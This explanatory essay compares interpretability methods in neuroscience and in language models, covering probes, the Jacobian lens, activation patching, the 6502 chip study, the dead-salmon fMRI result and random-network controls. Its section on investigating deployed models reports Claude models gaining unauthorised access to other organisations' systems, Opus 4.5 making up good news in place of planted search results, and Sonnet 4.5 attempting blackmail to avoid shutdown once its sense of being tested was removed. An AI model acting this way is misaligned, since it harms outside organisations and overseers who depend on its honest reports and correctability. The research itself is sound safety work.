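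Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare how the two fields move from one kind of evidence to the next. In their scheme, a researcher has to work out which kind of part to study (such as a single neuron or a pattern across many), whether the system uses the information found there, what operation the part performs, how the parts depend on one another, and what stays the same when the task or the network changes. Choices about measurement affect all of these. They don't insist on a fixed order, and the researcher may have to return to the beginning after a late result.

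### One formula for two decoders

Suppose a person in a scanner looks at pictures of faces and houses. For each picture, the scan gives a list of voxel values, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ. Multi-voxel pattern analysis, in its usual linear form, gives each voxel a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

probability of a face = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−score))

A score of 0 means the two are equally likely, and a score of 2 means an 88 per cent chance of a face. A program chooses the weights using labelled pictures, and the researcher then tests them on different pictures.

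A linear probe does the same calculation, except that the *x*s are activations instead of voxel values, and the label might be whether the subject of a sentence is plural. An artificial neuron also computes this kind of weighted sum before it applies its function *f*. So if a probe can decode a property from one layer, a neuron in the next layer could too, which is one reason both fields often prefer linear decoders to more powerful ones.

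The data are very different, though. Voxel values are noisy measurements of changes in the blood, and a scanning session may provide only a few hundred labelled examples. With 200 pictures and 10,000 voxels, a program can nearly always find weights that sort the training pictures perfectly, even if the labels are random. A researcher studying an artificial network can generate a million examples with almost none of this noise.

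In both fields, a decoder's weights are easy to misread. One voxel's value might be the response to a face plus the effect of the person's breathing, while a second voxel reflects only the breathing. The best decoder would subtract the second from the first, giving the second voxel a large negative weight. On a map of the weights, that voxel would look as important as the first, although it contains no information about faces. An unrelated feature in an artificial network can get a large weight for the same reason.

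### Continuous language from brain scans

Decoding speech from fMRI is harder than telling faces from houses, because the BOLD response to each word lasts about ten seconds. People speak more than two words per second, so a single image may reflect 20 words or more.

In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and two colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin got round this by predicting scans from words instead of words from scans. They scanned three people listening to stories, for 16 hours each, and used the recordings to train a model of each person's responses. To decode a new story, a language model proposed possible continuations, the first model predicted the scan each would produce, and the program kept the candidates whose predicted scans best matched the real one. It then repeated the process for the next words.

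The decoder captured the gist of what was said better than the wording. When a speaker said that she did not have her driver's licence yet, the decoder produced a sentence about a woman who had not started learning to drive. Its word error rate was 92 to 94 per cent, barely better than the 96 per cent for text that the language model produced without any brain data. But by a measure that compares meanings, the decoded text matched the story better than chance at 72 to 82 per cent of time points. The language model makes the sentences fluent, so their fluency does not show how much information came from the brain.

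The method also needed the participant's cooperation. A decoder trained on other people's scans did little better than chance, and participants could spoil the decoding by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story. In 2025 Tang and Huth reduced the training for a new person to about an hour by aligning that person's brain responses with those of people already scanned. The new person still has to lie motionless in a scanner and pay attention.

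### What a language model is poised to say

An ordinary probe can find only the concept that its training examples illustrate, so a researcher has to know what to look for. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a decoder that needs no labels, to look for the language model's counterpart to the brain activity that people can put into words. Anthropic's summary of the work, *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026), contrasts a deliberate plan for a shopping trip with the circuits that adjust a person's posture without the person noticing.

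The lens is based on the effects of small changes. If raising one number in a middle layer's vector by 0.01 raises a number in the final layer's vector by 0.02, the effect is 2. A table of all such effects is called a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues calculate one for each layer and average it over many positions in 1,000 prompts, including effects on later tokens as well as the current one:

*J* = average of (change in final vector ÷ change in middle vector)

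To read a vector *h* from that layer, they multiply it by *J* and then apply the model's own last step:

token scores = *W* × norm(*Jh*)

Here, norm rescales the vector, and *W* is the table the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for every token. The readout is the list of tokens with the highest scores. In a single prompt, a change might favour "Paris" only because the text is about capitals. Averaging over many prompts tends to cancel out such coincidences, leaving the words that the activation makes more likely in general. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out *J* and applies the last step directly, which works less well in earlier layers.

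In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top readout in several layers was "orange". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared in the readout, followed by "seven" in later layers. The model wrote only the sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and the readouts for 21, 42 and 49 reached the top in that order.

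To check whether the model uses these concepts, the researchers swapped them. Each word has its own direction in the activations. If an activation contains five units of the "spider" direction and one of "ant", the swap makes it one and five and changes nothing else. The model originally completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and after the swap it answered 6. On 50 such questions, swaps produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

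Swaps of the unspoken animal took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model works out the animal first. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction already contains some of the answer "8", so that the swap changes the answer directly. In another test, the researchers replaced one concept with another in prompts that asked for different facts about it, such as a country's capital, language or continent. Only 76 of 192 swaps produced the intended answer, or 101 when they doubled the strength. Swaps of countries worked best and swaps of number words worked poorly, either because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or because the lens has the wrong directions for them.

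The experiments take their name from global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, write that swapping the workspace's contents "remains a dream for neuroscientists". They also point out that the brain sustains the contents of its workspace through loops of activity, which a transformer lacks within a single pass, and that the theory predicts special neurons with long fibres, whereas the lens directions share their units with everything else. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences.

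Dehaene and Naccache had asked for evidence of "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing way a faint stimulus enters awareness. Gurnee and colleagues then gave the model sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a blend of two countries' input vectors. As they changed the blend, the activation shifted smoothly in early layers, but from a little over a third of the way through the network onward, it jumped from one country's pattern to the other's.

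The lens has obvious limitations. It can show only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It ranks individual words by score, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" might all appear with no indication of how they relate. Readouts from the first third of the network are mostly noise, and the researchers can't make sense of some later ones. In October Ayonrinde and Lindsey described an improved version, the J++ lens. It sorts each layer's activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters with poor readouts. It also calculates the Jacobians differently and filters out spurious words. In preliminary tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

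### Information that goes unused

A decoder can find information in a system's activity that the system never uses. In 2018 Tijl Grootswagers and colleagues looked for brain areas whose activity could reveal the category of an object in a picture. They reasoned that if people rely on that activity to categorise objects, pictures that are easy to decode should also be easy for people to categorise. Hu and colleagues cite their finding that the category could be decoded across much of the visual system, but that activity in only some of those areas predicted how people categorised the pictures. The link was strongest towards the front of the ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain.

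That experiment relied on a correlation. With artificial networks, researchers can delete the information. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues did this in BERT, an early language model. They trained a probe to detect a property such as a word's part of speech, then removed the probe's direction from the activations:

*h*′ = *h* − (*w* · *h*)*w*

Here *w* is the probe's list of weights, scaled to a length of 1, and *w* · *h* measures how much of that direction the activation *h* contains. The researchers then trained a new probe on what remained and repeated the process until the property was no longer decodable. A probe's accuracy was a poor indicator of how much the deletion affected the model's predictions.

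The Jacobian lens can also pick up information the model isn't using. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the readout whatever the task. When they swapped it for "French", the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish, and it could still tell when someone had inserted a French sentence.

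A model can also use a concept that doesn't appear in the readout. To write text with lines of equal width, a model has to keep track of how many characters it has used, yet no numbers appeared in the lens while it wrote. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and a swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap had no effect on where the model ended its lines.

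Gurnee and colleagues also built an ordinary kind of probe for 90 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, averaging activations to get a direction for that step. They then split the direction into a part built from 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent, or 6 per cent when the researchers prevented it from affecting the lens part. Most of what the probe detected therefore contributed little to the model's answers to these questions.

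### Silencing and replacing activity

The oldest way to find out what a part of the brain does is to see which abilities are lost when it is damaged. But a lesion is permanent, and the brain may adapt before anyone tests it. Drugs can silence an area for a few hours. Optogenetics is much faster. Researchers give chosen neurons a gene, originally from algae, for a channel that opens in response to light. A flash from an optical fibre then makes those neurons fire within milliseconds. To silence a patch of cortex, researchers can make its inhibitory neurons fire, which quietens most of the others. They usually control many cells of one type together, because current methods cannot set thousands of neurons to individually chosen levels of activity.

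In an artificial network, researchers can set any activation to any number, but they have to decide which number counts as "off". If a neuron's activation is usually between 8 and 10, setting it to zero puts the network in a state it never normally enters. Setting it to its average of 9 removes the information the neuron carries about the current input while keeping its activation in the usual range.

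Activation patching avoids this choice by using values from another run. Take the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Suppose that the score for Paris minus the score for Rome is 4 in the first run and −4 in the second. A researcher reruns the second prompt with one group of activations copied from the first, and the difference becomes 2. The patch has recovered three-quarters of the effect:

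(2 − (−4)) ÷ (4 − (−4)) = 0.75

If she instead measures the probability of Paris, considering only the two cities, the values are 98, 2 and 88 per cent, and the same patch seems to recover about 90 per cent. Hu and colleagues warn that results depend on the measure and on how the researcher alters the prompt, so a seemingly precise percentage may reflect the method as much as the network.

How much the researcher replaces also matters. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (Maghsoudi and Mishra, 2026) studied an artificial network that turns recordings from electrodes in one person's brain into speech. The person said sentences aloud, mouthed them or imagined saying them, and the network did better with spoken sentences than with imagined ones. Copying a whole layer's activations from a spoken sentence into the run for an imagined one improved the output.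 But that improvement was bound to happen, because the later layers then receive exactly what they would have received from the spoken sentence.

The partial patches are more informative. At the first stage, the most helpful group was 16 of the 64 channels, and at the next it was a stretch of about a quarter of the sequence. Small groups of units mattered more than any single one. These results describe how the decoder handles spoken and imagined speech, and the person's brain may handle them differently. Testing that in the same way would require copying the brain activity of a person speaking into the brain of a person imagining speech, which nobody can do.

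### The songbird and the missing attention head

Even when silencing a brain area clearly disrupts a behavior, the animal may not need that area for the behavior. Zebra finches learn a song and repeat it precisely. In 2015, Timothy Otchy and colleagues used a drug to silence Nif, a small area that sends signals to the bird's main song-control area, and this immediately and severely disrupted the song. But birds with permanent lesions of Nif recovered their songs within days.

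The researchers found the explanation in the song-control area downstream of Nif. Suddenly losing input from Nif disturbed activity there, and the disturbance faded over the days in which the song came back. The effect of silencing Nif therefore included the disturbance in another area as well as the loss of whatever Nif itself contributes. Similarly, silencing the motor cortex in rats disrupted a learned movement that they could recover after a permanent lesion.

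Artificial networks can compensate for a removed part within a single run, which leads to the opposite mistake. Each attention step in a transformer has several units, called heads, that work in parallel. In 2024 Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda removed heads one at a time from a range of language models and found that later parts often made up for some of the loss. If a head adds 2 to the score of the right word but removing it lowers the score by only 1.2, the drop understates what the head normally does. Hu and colleagues note that the amount of self-repair varies between inputs, so researchers can't apply a standard correction.

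Some of this repair is arithmetic, because a transformer rescales its final vector to a standard size before calculating its scores. For example, the vector (3, 4) has a length of 5, and rescaling it to a length of 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). If a researcher removes the 3, the vector becomes (0, 4), which rescales to (0, 1). The second number has grown from 0.8 to 1, although no part of the network has done anything new. Rushing and Nanda also found neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and stop doing so when that output is removed.

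A researcher can separate these effects in the network by removing a head while holding everything downstream at its original values, then letting the later parts respond and measuring the difference. Otchy and colleagues could record from the song-control area, but they could not hold it in its normal state while they silenced Nif.

### How the parts depend on one another

Once researchers know that several parts matter, they still need to know how those parts work together. A 2016 study of mice by Nuo Li and colleagues shows one way to find out. The mice felt the position of a pole with their whiskers, waited, and then licked left or right. During the wait, the activity of neurons in a region at the front of the motor cortex predicted which way the mouse would lick. Each hemisphere contains one half of this region. Each half might maintain the plan to lick left or right on its own, each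 might hold a spare copy of it, or each might depend on the other.

Li and colleagues used optogenetics to silence one half briefly. This disrupted its activity, but the pattern soon returned. When they silenced both halves, the pattern did not return before the end of the wait. One half can therefore restore the plan in the other. The researchers also cut the fibres between the hemispheres and found that each half could still maintain a plan by itself. Recordings of undisturbed activity could not have shown these results, because both halves contain the plan throughout an ordinary trial.

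### What full access makes cheaper

Full access helps most with the early steps in Hu and colleagues' scheme. Researchers can easily find out what is decodable from a network's activity when examples take almost no effort to obtain. They can also easily test whether the network uses that information, since every test can start from the same unmodified network. In a brain, each such test may require surgery and many repeated trials, and the animal may adapt in the meantime.

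The next step is to find out what operation a part performs. These experiments are also easy to run, but researchers have to think of rival explanations that predict different results. If a model fails when a head is removed, many accounts of what the head does could explain the failure, as was true of silencing Nif. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to predict where and when an effect should appear and what should stay the same. The Spanish experiment followed this pattern, since the theory predicted that the swap would change the model's reports but not its ability to continue the text.

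There are too many possible experiments to work out the organisation by trying them all. A.X K2 has about 30 million neurons, which makes 450 trillion pairs. At 10,000 tests per second, silencing every pair on a single prompt would take about 1,400 years. Li and colleagues needed to test only a few combinations because anatomy suggested which parts to compare. Artificial networks have layers and heads, but seldom any division as obvious as the brain's two hemispheres.

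Even with full access, researchers also have to decide which kind of part to study. In the prefrontal cortex, they can still decode details of a task after leaving out all the neurons that respond selectively to those details, so a study of selective neurons alone would miss information carried by the others. In artificial networks, some single units affect behaviour as their labels suggest, but a unit's selectivity can also be a poor guide to its importance.

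Copying a network doesn't help with the last step, finding out what stays the same in other networks, because a copy has the same peculiarities as the original. Researchers have to train or obtain different networks. Hu and colleagues cite work in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model sizes while the components carrying it out changed. Neuroscientists can't avoid this kind of variation, because every animal is different.

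### Investigating deployed models

Investigators have to find an incident before they can use internal readings to explain it. In 2026 Anthropic assessed four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It found the first three by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts, and the fourth case was found later.

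Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to re-examine a puzzling episode from a safety audit of Claude Opus 4.5. An auditing program had told the model to search for anything it was curious about, and the model chose recent interpretability research. The program returned fake search results in which Anthropic had closed its interpretability team and released unsafe models. In its answer, the model omitted these claims and made up advances in interpretability instead.

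While the model was processing the search results, the readout included "fake", "injection", "prompt" and "fraud". This suggests that the model had taken the results for a prompt injection, which is text planted to manipulate an AI system. An investigator reading only the transcript might instead suspect it of covering up bad news about its maker. Suspecting an injection would explain why the model ignored the results, but not why it made up good news instead of saying that they looked false. The researchers describe no swap or ablation in this case, so the evidence that this suspicion made the model ignore the results is the readout and its timing.

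In another case the researchers did intervene. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a well-known test in which an AI assistant with access to company email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. As the model read the emails, the readout included "leverage", "threat" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71 per cent of them it wrote that the situation was a test. The researchers then removed the directions for about 30 words such as "fictional", "scenario" and "simulation". After that, the model mentioned a test in only 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

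The experiment is good evidence that those directions affect the model's behaviour, but how they do so is less clear. By design, these directions make the model more likely to say words such as "fictional", so removing them would make it mention a test less often even if it still recognised one. The model also reasons in writing before it acts, and writing that it is being tested could make it less likely to attempt blackmail. The 13 attempts might therefore reflect a change in what the model recognised, in what it wrote, or in both.

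The words "leverage" and "threat" are also ambiguous. A person reading the same emails would probably think of blackmail without intending to commit it, and a list of separate words doesn't show whether the model was planning blackmail or had only recognised the opportunity. Even with the directions removed, the model declined to commit blackmail in 167 of the 180 runs, often on the grounds that it is wrong. The readings also can't establish how the model would behave in a real office, where its evidence that the situation was genuine would come from the emails rather than from a researcher deleting its doubts.

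## Testing the methods on systems whose workings are known

Nobody has an independent record of what Claude Sonnet 4.5 was planning when it read the emails about the affair, so researchers can't check the lens readings against one. Most findings about brains have the same problem. Researchers can instead test a method on a system they already understand and see whether the results match the known answer, called the ground truth. They can also test it on a system that has nothing to find and see whether it still produces a positive result.

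### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, the chip used in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a near-identical version, the Atari games console. A team called Visual6502 had dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, or electrical switches, connect. Their map was accurate enough for a simulation to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours, as if it were an animal. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play, so they recorded ten seconds of each game starting up.

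An engineer would explain that the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it into signals that switch other parts on or off. If the instruction is to add, one of those parts adds the numbers held in two small stores, called registers, and saves the result. The adding circuit consists of single-bit adders made of logic gates, each of which is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods that neuroscientists use on animals would lead to anything like this account.

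They began with the wiring, using a program that sorts cells in a connectome by their connections. The program grouped the transistors around three registers into types. One type stored data between ticks of the chip's clock, two others mostly inverted signals, and another controlled when the registers exchanged data with the rest of the chip. These groups reflect real differences in how the transistors are used, but physically the chip has only one type of transistor. Someone who knew only these groups would still not know that the registers hold numbers or that the chip adds them.

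Next, Jonas and Kording damaged the chip one transistor at a time, forcing each to stay on and checking whether each game still drew its first frame. They reported that 1,565 transistors made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. (These counts add up to 3,511, so there is a small error somewhere.) A neuroscientist who found a cell that mattered for only one behaviour might well name it after that behaviour, and they joke that there may be a "Donkey Kong transistor".

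Calling this a "*Donkey Kong* transistor" would be misleading because the transistor does the same simple job in every game. Suppose it is part of an adder and has to switch off whenever two particular bits are both 1. If it is stuck on, the chip gets only those sums wrong. *Donkey Kong* fails if its start-up code includes such a sum, and the other two games run if theirs does not. The experiment would then show only which of the three games happened to use such a sum at start-up, and a fourth game might need the same transistor.

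Jonas and Kording tested what individual transistors respond to by counting each switch from off to on as a spike and comparing the spike rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, some preferring one level and others following a more complicated curve. The paper shows five, none of which has a direct role in setting a pixel's brightness. The tuning probably arose because the code and the picture both change as a game moves from one stage to the next.

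They also averaged the switching within regions of the chip, much as a voxel or a local field potential averages over many neurons. Each region had its own rhythms, and the mix of frequencies looked surprisingly like that in a brain recording. Neuroscientists have suggested that such rhythms are a clue to how brain areas compute and communicate, but in the chip they are a by-product of repeated operations.

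Granger causality is a way of estimating which region influences which. A program predicts a region's activity from that region's own past, then tries again with the past of a second region added:

prediction 1: *Y* now, from the past of *Y*

prediction 2: *Y* now, from the past of *Y* and the past of *X*

Statisticians say that *X* "Granger-causes" *Y* if adding *X*'s past to *Y*'s own past clearly improves predictions of *Y*. The method correctly found that the chip's decoder affects its status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. But it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers in *Pitfall*, and in *Donkey Kong* it reported communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. Despite its name, the method measures prediction rather than causation. Headaches, for example, can predict relief from Parkinson's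 disease without causing it.

Finally, Jonas and Kording analyzed the activity of every transistor at once. A program compressed it into six underlying signals, a number they chose by hand because it gave the most interpretable results. They compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two of the six matched the two phases of the chip's clock, and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. A neuroscientist who found such matches in a brain would probably take them as evidence of which signals matter there. The clock does matter to the chip, but it ticks the same way whatever the chip is computing.

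### Is a chip a fair test?

Brains differ from chips in ways that could weaken the comparison. Neurons are analog and noisy, work slowly but in parallel, and typically have several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. Brains also evolved, while a small team designed the 6502 in a few years. Jonas and Kording accept these differences but argue that many of them should make the chip easier to understand. It has a few thousand parts of one type, it behaves identically every time, and the researchers could record or change anything in it. They see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on a brain.

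This reply is more convincing for some methods than for others. Granger causality is a general statistical tool, so its mistakes on the chip are worrying wherever people use it. How well tuning curves and regional averages work depends more on how a system is organised. The chip sends every addition through the same circuit whatever the game, whereas large parts of the brain specialise in vision or movement, and fMRI located the human counterpart of the motion area V5. Jonas and Kording accept that this specialisation may make tuning curves better justified in brains. But they point out that cells within one brain area respond in very different ways, and that locating a process is only a first step towards explaining how it works.

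A critic could also say that they used old methods and too few tasks. They agree that their tools were "classic" ones taught to graduate students, and that newer ones might reveal more. They could also have written a program that only added numbers, which would have made the damage experiments much easier to interpret, but they decided against it because nobody can make a brain perform one operation at a time. This slightly understates what neuroscientists can do, since they design tasks to isolate a process, such as the wait between feeling a pole and licking in Li's experiment on mice. Even so, the mouse is also paying attention, controlling its muscles and anticipating a drink during that wait.

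Jonas and Kording claim that collecting more data of the same kind and analyzing it in the same ways would not have led anyone to the engineer's account. They do not conclude that the methods are worthless. The simulation they studied could not have been built without the wiring map.

### The dead salmon

The tests on the chip showed that methods can miss a known answer. *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) showed that they can also find an answer where none exists. The researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They then tested each voxel for a difference between the photograph and rest periods.

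A voxel counted as active if a difference that large would occur by chance less than one time in 1,000. That sounds strict, but the search covered 8,064 voxels:

expected false positives = 8,064 × 0.001 ≈ 8

If the voxels were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be:

1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁶⁴ ≈ 0.9997

The scan produced 16 active voxels, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. The team had required active voxels to come in groups of at least three, but this gave little protection against false positives. These tend to come in clumps because neighbouring voxels share noise and because the team had used software to blur the images, as most researchers do.

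The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of a false positive by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false positive in the salmon below 5 per cent, each voxel would need a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 8,064, or about six in a million. Because neighbouring voxels are not independent, this is stricter than necessary and can hide real effects. Bennett and colleagues used two less strict corrections and found no active voxels with either, even when they relaxed the threshold to 25 per cent.

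Every major software package already included these corrections, but many researchers did not use them. In the journal version of the salmon study, Bennett, Baird and colleagues reported that 193 of 260 papers in *NeuroImage* in 2008 used them, as did between 60 and 75 per cent of papers in four other journals. At one conference session, nine of 42 posters did. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* later examined 388 studies and found uncorrected results to be much rarer than in earlier surveys, which had put them at 41, 19 and 6 per cent.

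### When the correction is wrong

A correction can also fail if its assumptions are wrong. Most fMRI studies look for clusters of active voxels instead of testing each voxel separately. The software first marks every voxel that passes a fairly lenient threshold. It then tests whether any cluster of marked voxels is larger than chance would produce, which requires a theory of how large clusters get by chance.

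Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested that theory on real scans of people at rest. They invented timetables for tasks that nobody had performed and ran 3 million group analyses looking for activity that followed them. No more than about 5 per cent of the analyses should have found any. The three most popular software packages met this standard when they tested voxels one at a time, but found too many false clusters.

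The packages assumed that the similarity between two voxels falls off with distance along a bell-shaped curve. In real scans, distant voxels resemble each other more than this curve implies, so noise produces large clusters more often than the theory predicts. The packages also assumed that scans are equally smooth all over the brain, which they are not. A permutation test avoids both assumptions. To compare two groups, it repeatedly reassigns people to the groups at random and records the largest cluster each time. The recorded sizes show how large a cluster chance can produce. When Eklund and colleagues compared two groups this way, the error rate stayed at 5 per cent.

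Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, replied that the cluster test fails only when researchers use a lenient threshold in the first step, and that this weakness was already well known. The threshold does make a big difference, but Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, found that the standard tests still produced too many false positives in some data at the stricter threshold of 0.001. Lowering the permitted error rate at the final step from 5 to 1 per cent ought to remove 80 per cent of the false positives, but in one package it removed only about 31 per cent.

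Some errors had a physical cause. In one set of scans, the signal around a large vein at the top of the head happened to follow the invented timetable in many people. This led even the permutation test to produce false positives when the researchers used it to look for activity within a single group, until they trained a program to remove such artefacts.

The 2016 paper seemed to imply that a large part of the fMRI literature was unreliable. The researchers published a correction and later estimated that about 2,500 of 23,000 studies had used the most problematic setting. Nobody knows how many of those findings are false, because a real effect can also pass a faulty test. In the updated survey, 121 of the 270 studies that tested clusters still used a threshold more lenient than 0.001, and another 21 did not report one.

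### Readable features in untrained networks

An artificial network provides a better control than the dead salmon, because researchers can keep its architecture and replace everything it has learned with random numbers. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia, a family of language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of both the normal models and several randomised versions.

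A language model then described each feature. To score each description, the researchers marked tokens in new texts and had a language model use the description to judge whether they had marked the right ones. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Scores were near 0.5 in a control version that replaced each token with fresh noise every time it appeared.

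The control suggests that an autoencoder can find features in a random network, such as one that responds to the word "dog", because the network still turns the same token into the same numbers. The description of such a feature will be accurate, but it won't reflect anything the network learned, because the network was never trained.

Heap and colleagues looked for this by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. They used entropy, which in bits is:

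entropy = −Σ*p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of the feature's activity that falls on each token. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3. In trained networks the entropy rose in later layers, as it should if the features become more abstract, while in random networks it tended to stay low. So the autoencoders found something different in the trained networks, but the usual score did not reflect the difference.

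The problem depends on the model and the data. Random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored noticeably worse than trained ones, and in earlier work by others, scores clearly distinguished trained single-layer networks from random ones. Autoencoders also found much more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing networks than in random ones. The simulation test that Tigges and colleagues used is less likely to mislead, because it measures how much lost performance a description can restore, and a random network has no performance to lose.

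### Planting the answer

Random networks can expose a method's false positives, but finding out what it misses requires a case where the right answer is known. Heap and colleagues generated artificial data from a set of known features and checked whether autoencoders could recover them. The autoencoders recovered the features almost perfectly, as long as they were large enough and the penalty on active features was within the right range. In a real model the features aren't known in advance, so researchers can't choose the penalty by checking which value recovers them.

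Other researchers plant whole algorithms in a network. Tracr, which Google DeepMind released in 2023, is a compiler that converts a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know exactly what the steps of the computation are and where they happen. But compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones. InterpBench, a collection from 2024, contains transformers trained to follow a specified algorithm, so their weights are more natural. A method that can't find a planted algorithm is unlikely to work on an ordinary language model. Finding one is weaker evidence that the method will work there, because planted algorithms are short by design and an ordinary model may not contain algorithms that are as neat.

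These tests also count only the planted algorithm as correct. If a different algorithm fits the network equally well, a researcher who reports it will lose marks, even though no experiment can show that it is wrong.

### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

The sources of an MEG signal are not identifiable, because several patterns of current fit the same readings. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether complete access makes the explanation of an artificial network identifiable, using networks small enough to check every possibility.

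Their main example computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There is more than one way to build it from simpler logical steps:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

| A | B | A or B | A and B | A and not B | B and not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
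| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both recipes give the same answers but calculate different things along the way, so a researcher who looks inside the network should be able to tell which one it uses. The network had two layers of three neurons each between its inputs and its output. Méloux and colleagues tried to explain it in the two ways interpretability researchers normally use.

They first deleted parts of the network in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to assign a logical operation to each neuron in a circuit. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes "A or B" if activations above 0.25 count as "true", but "A and B" if the cut-off is 0.75. Choices like this multiply from layer to layer, and each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent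 interpretations, or about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for parts of the network that might carry out their steps. They tested each match by using activation patching to check whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. In total, 159 different matches passed this test perfectly, with at least one for each algorithm.

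These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. With only six neurons in the middle of the network, many of the 85 circuits must overlap heavily, and Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm found in two places as two explanations. The neuron in the example computes half the sum of its inputs, and the ambiguity comes from requiring a logical label. But the two algorithms in the second test are different accounts of the computation, and a strict intervention test could not distinguish between them.

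Larger networks had more explanations. As the researchers widened the layers from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had a single interpretation in the first approach, and fewer than 2 per cent had a single match in the second. Training a network to do several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. More than one explanation remained even when the researchers preferred the simplest.

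Nobody can run the same count on a language model, but Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears as networks grow should explain why.

If two explanations make the same predictions, people who only want predictions may not need to choose between them. Classical mechanics has two formulations that describe the world in different terms and predict the same motions, and physicists use whichever is convenient. But an investigator who wants to know whether Claude Opus 4.5 was covering up bad news or ignoring a suspected trick needs to rule out one of those explanations.

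### Explanations as estimates

Méloux and several colleagues returned to the subject in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025), which argues that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. On this view, someone who reports a circuit should say which other circuits fit about as well, just as a pollster reports a margin of error.

The researcher first decides which questions the explanation has to answer, which explanations are allowed, and how to score a wrong answer. One question might be what the network would output if a certain neuron were silenced. The error of an explanation is then an average:

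error = average over the questions of (distance between the network's answer and the explanation's answer)

If a single explanation has the lowest error, the task is identifiable. If several tie, the researcher should report all of them. Extra questions can rule out some of the tied explanations, because one that has answered every question correctly so far may fail the next. In the XOR network, asking only about outputs would leave all 85 circuits tied.

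The paper also recommends comparing every result with results from randomised networks. The calculation is simple. If a trained network scores higher than all of *B* random ones, the probability of that happening by chance is:

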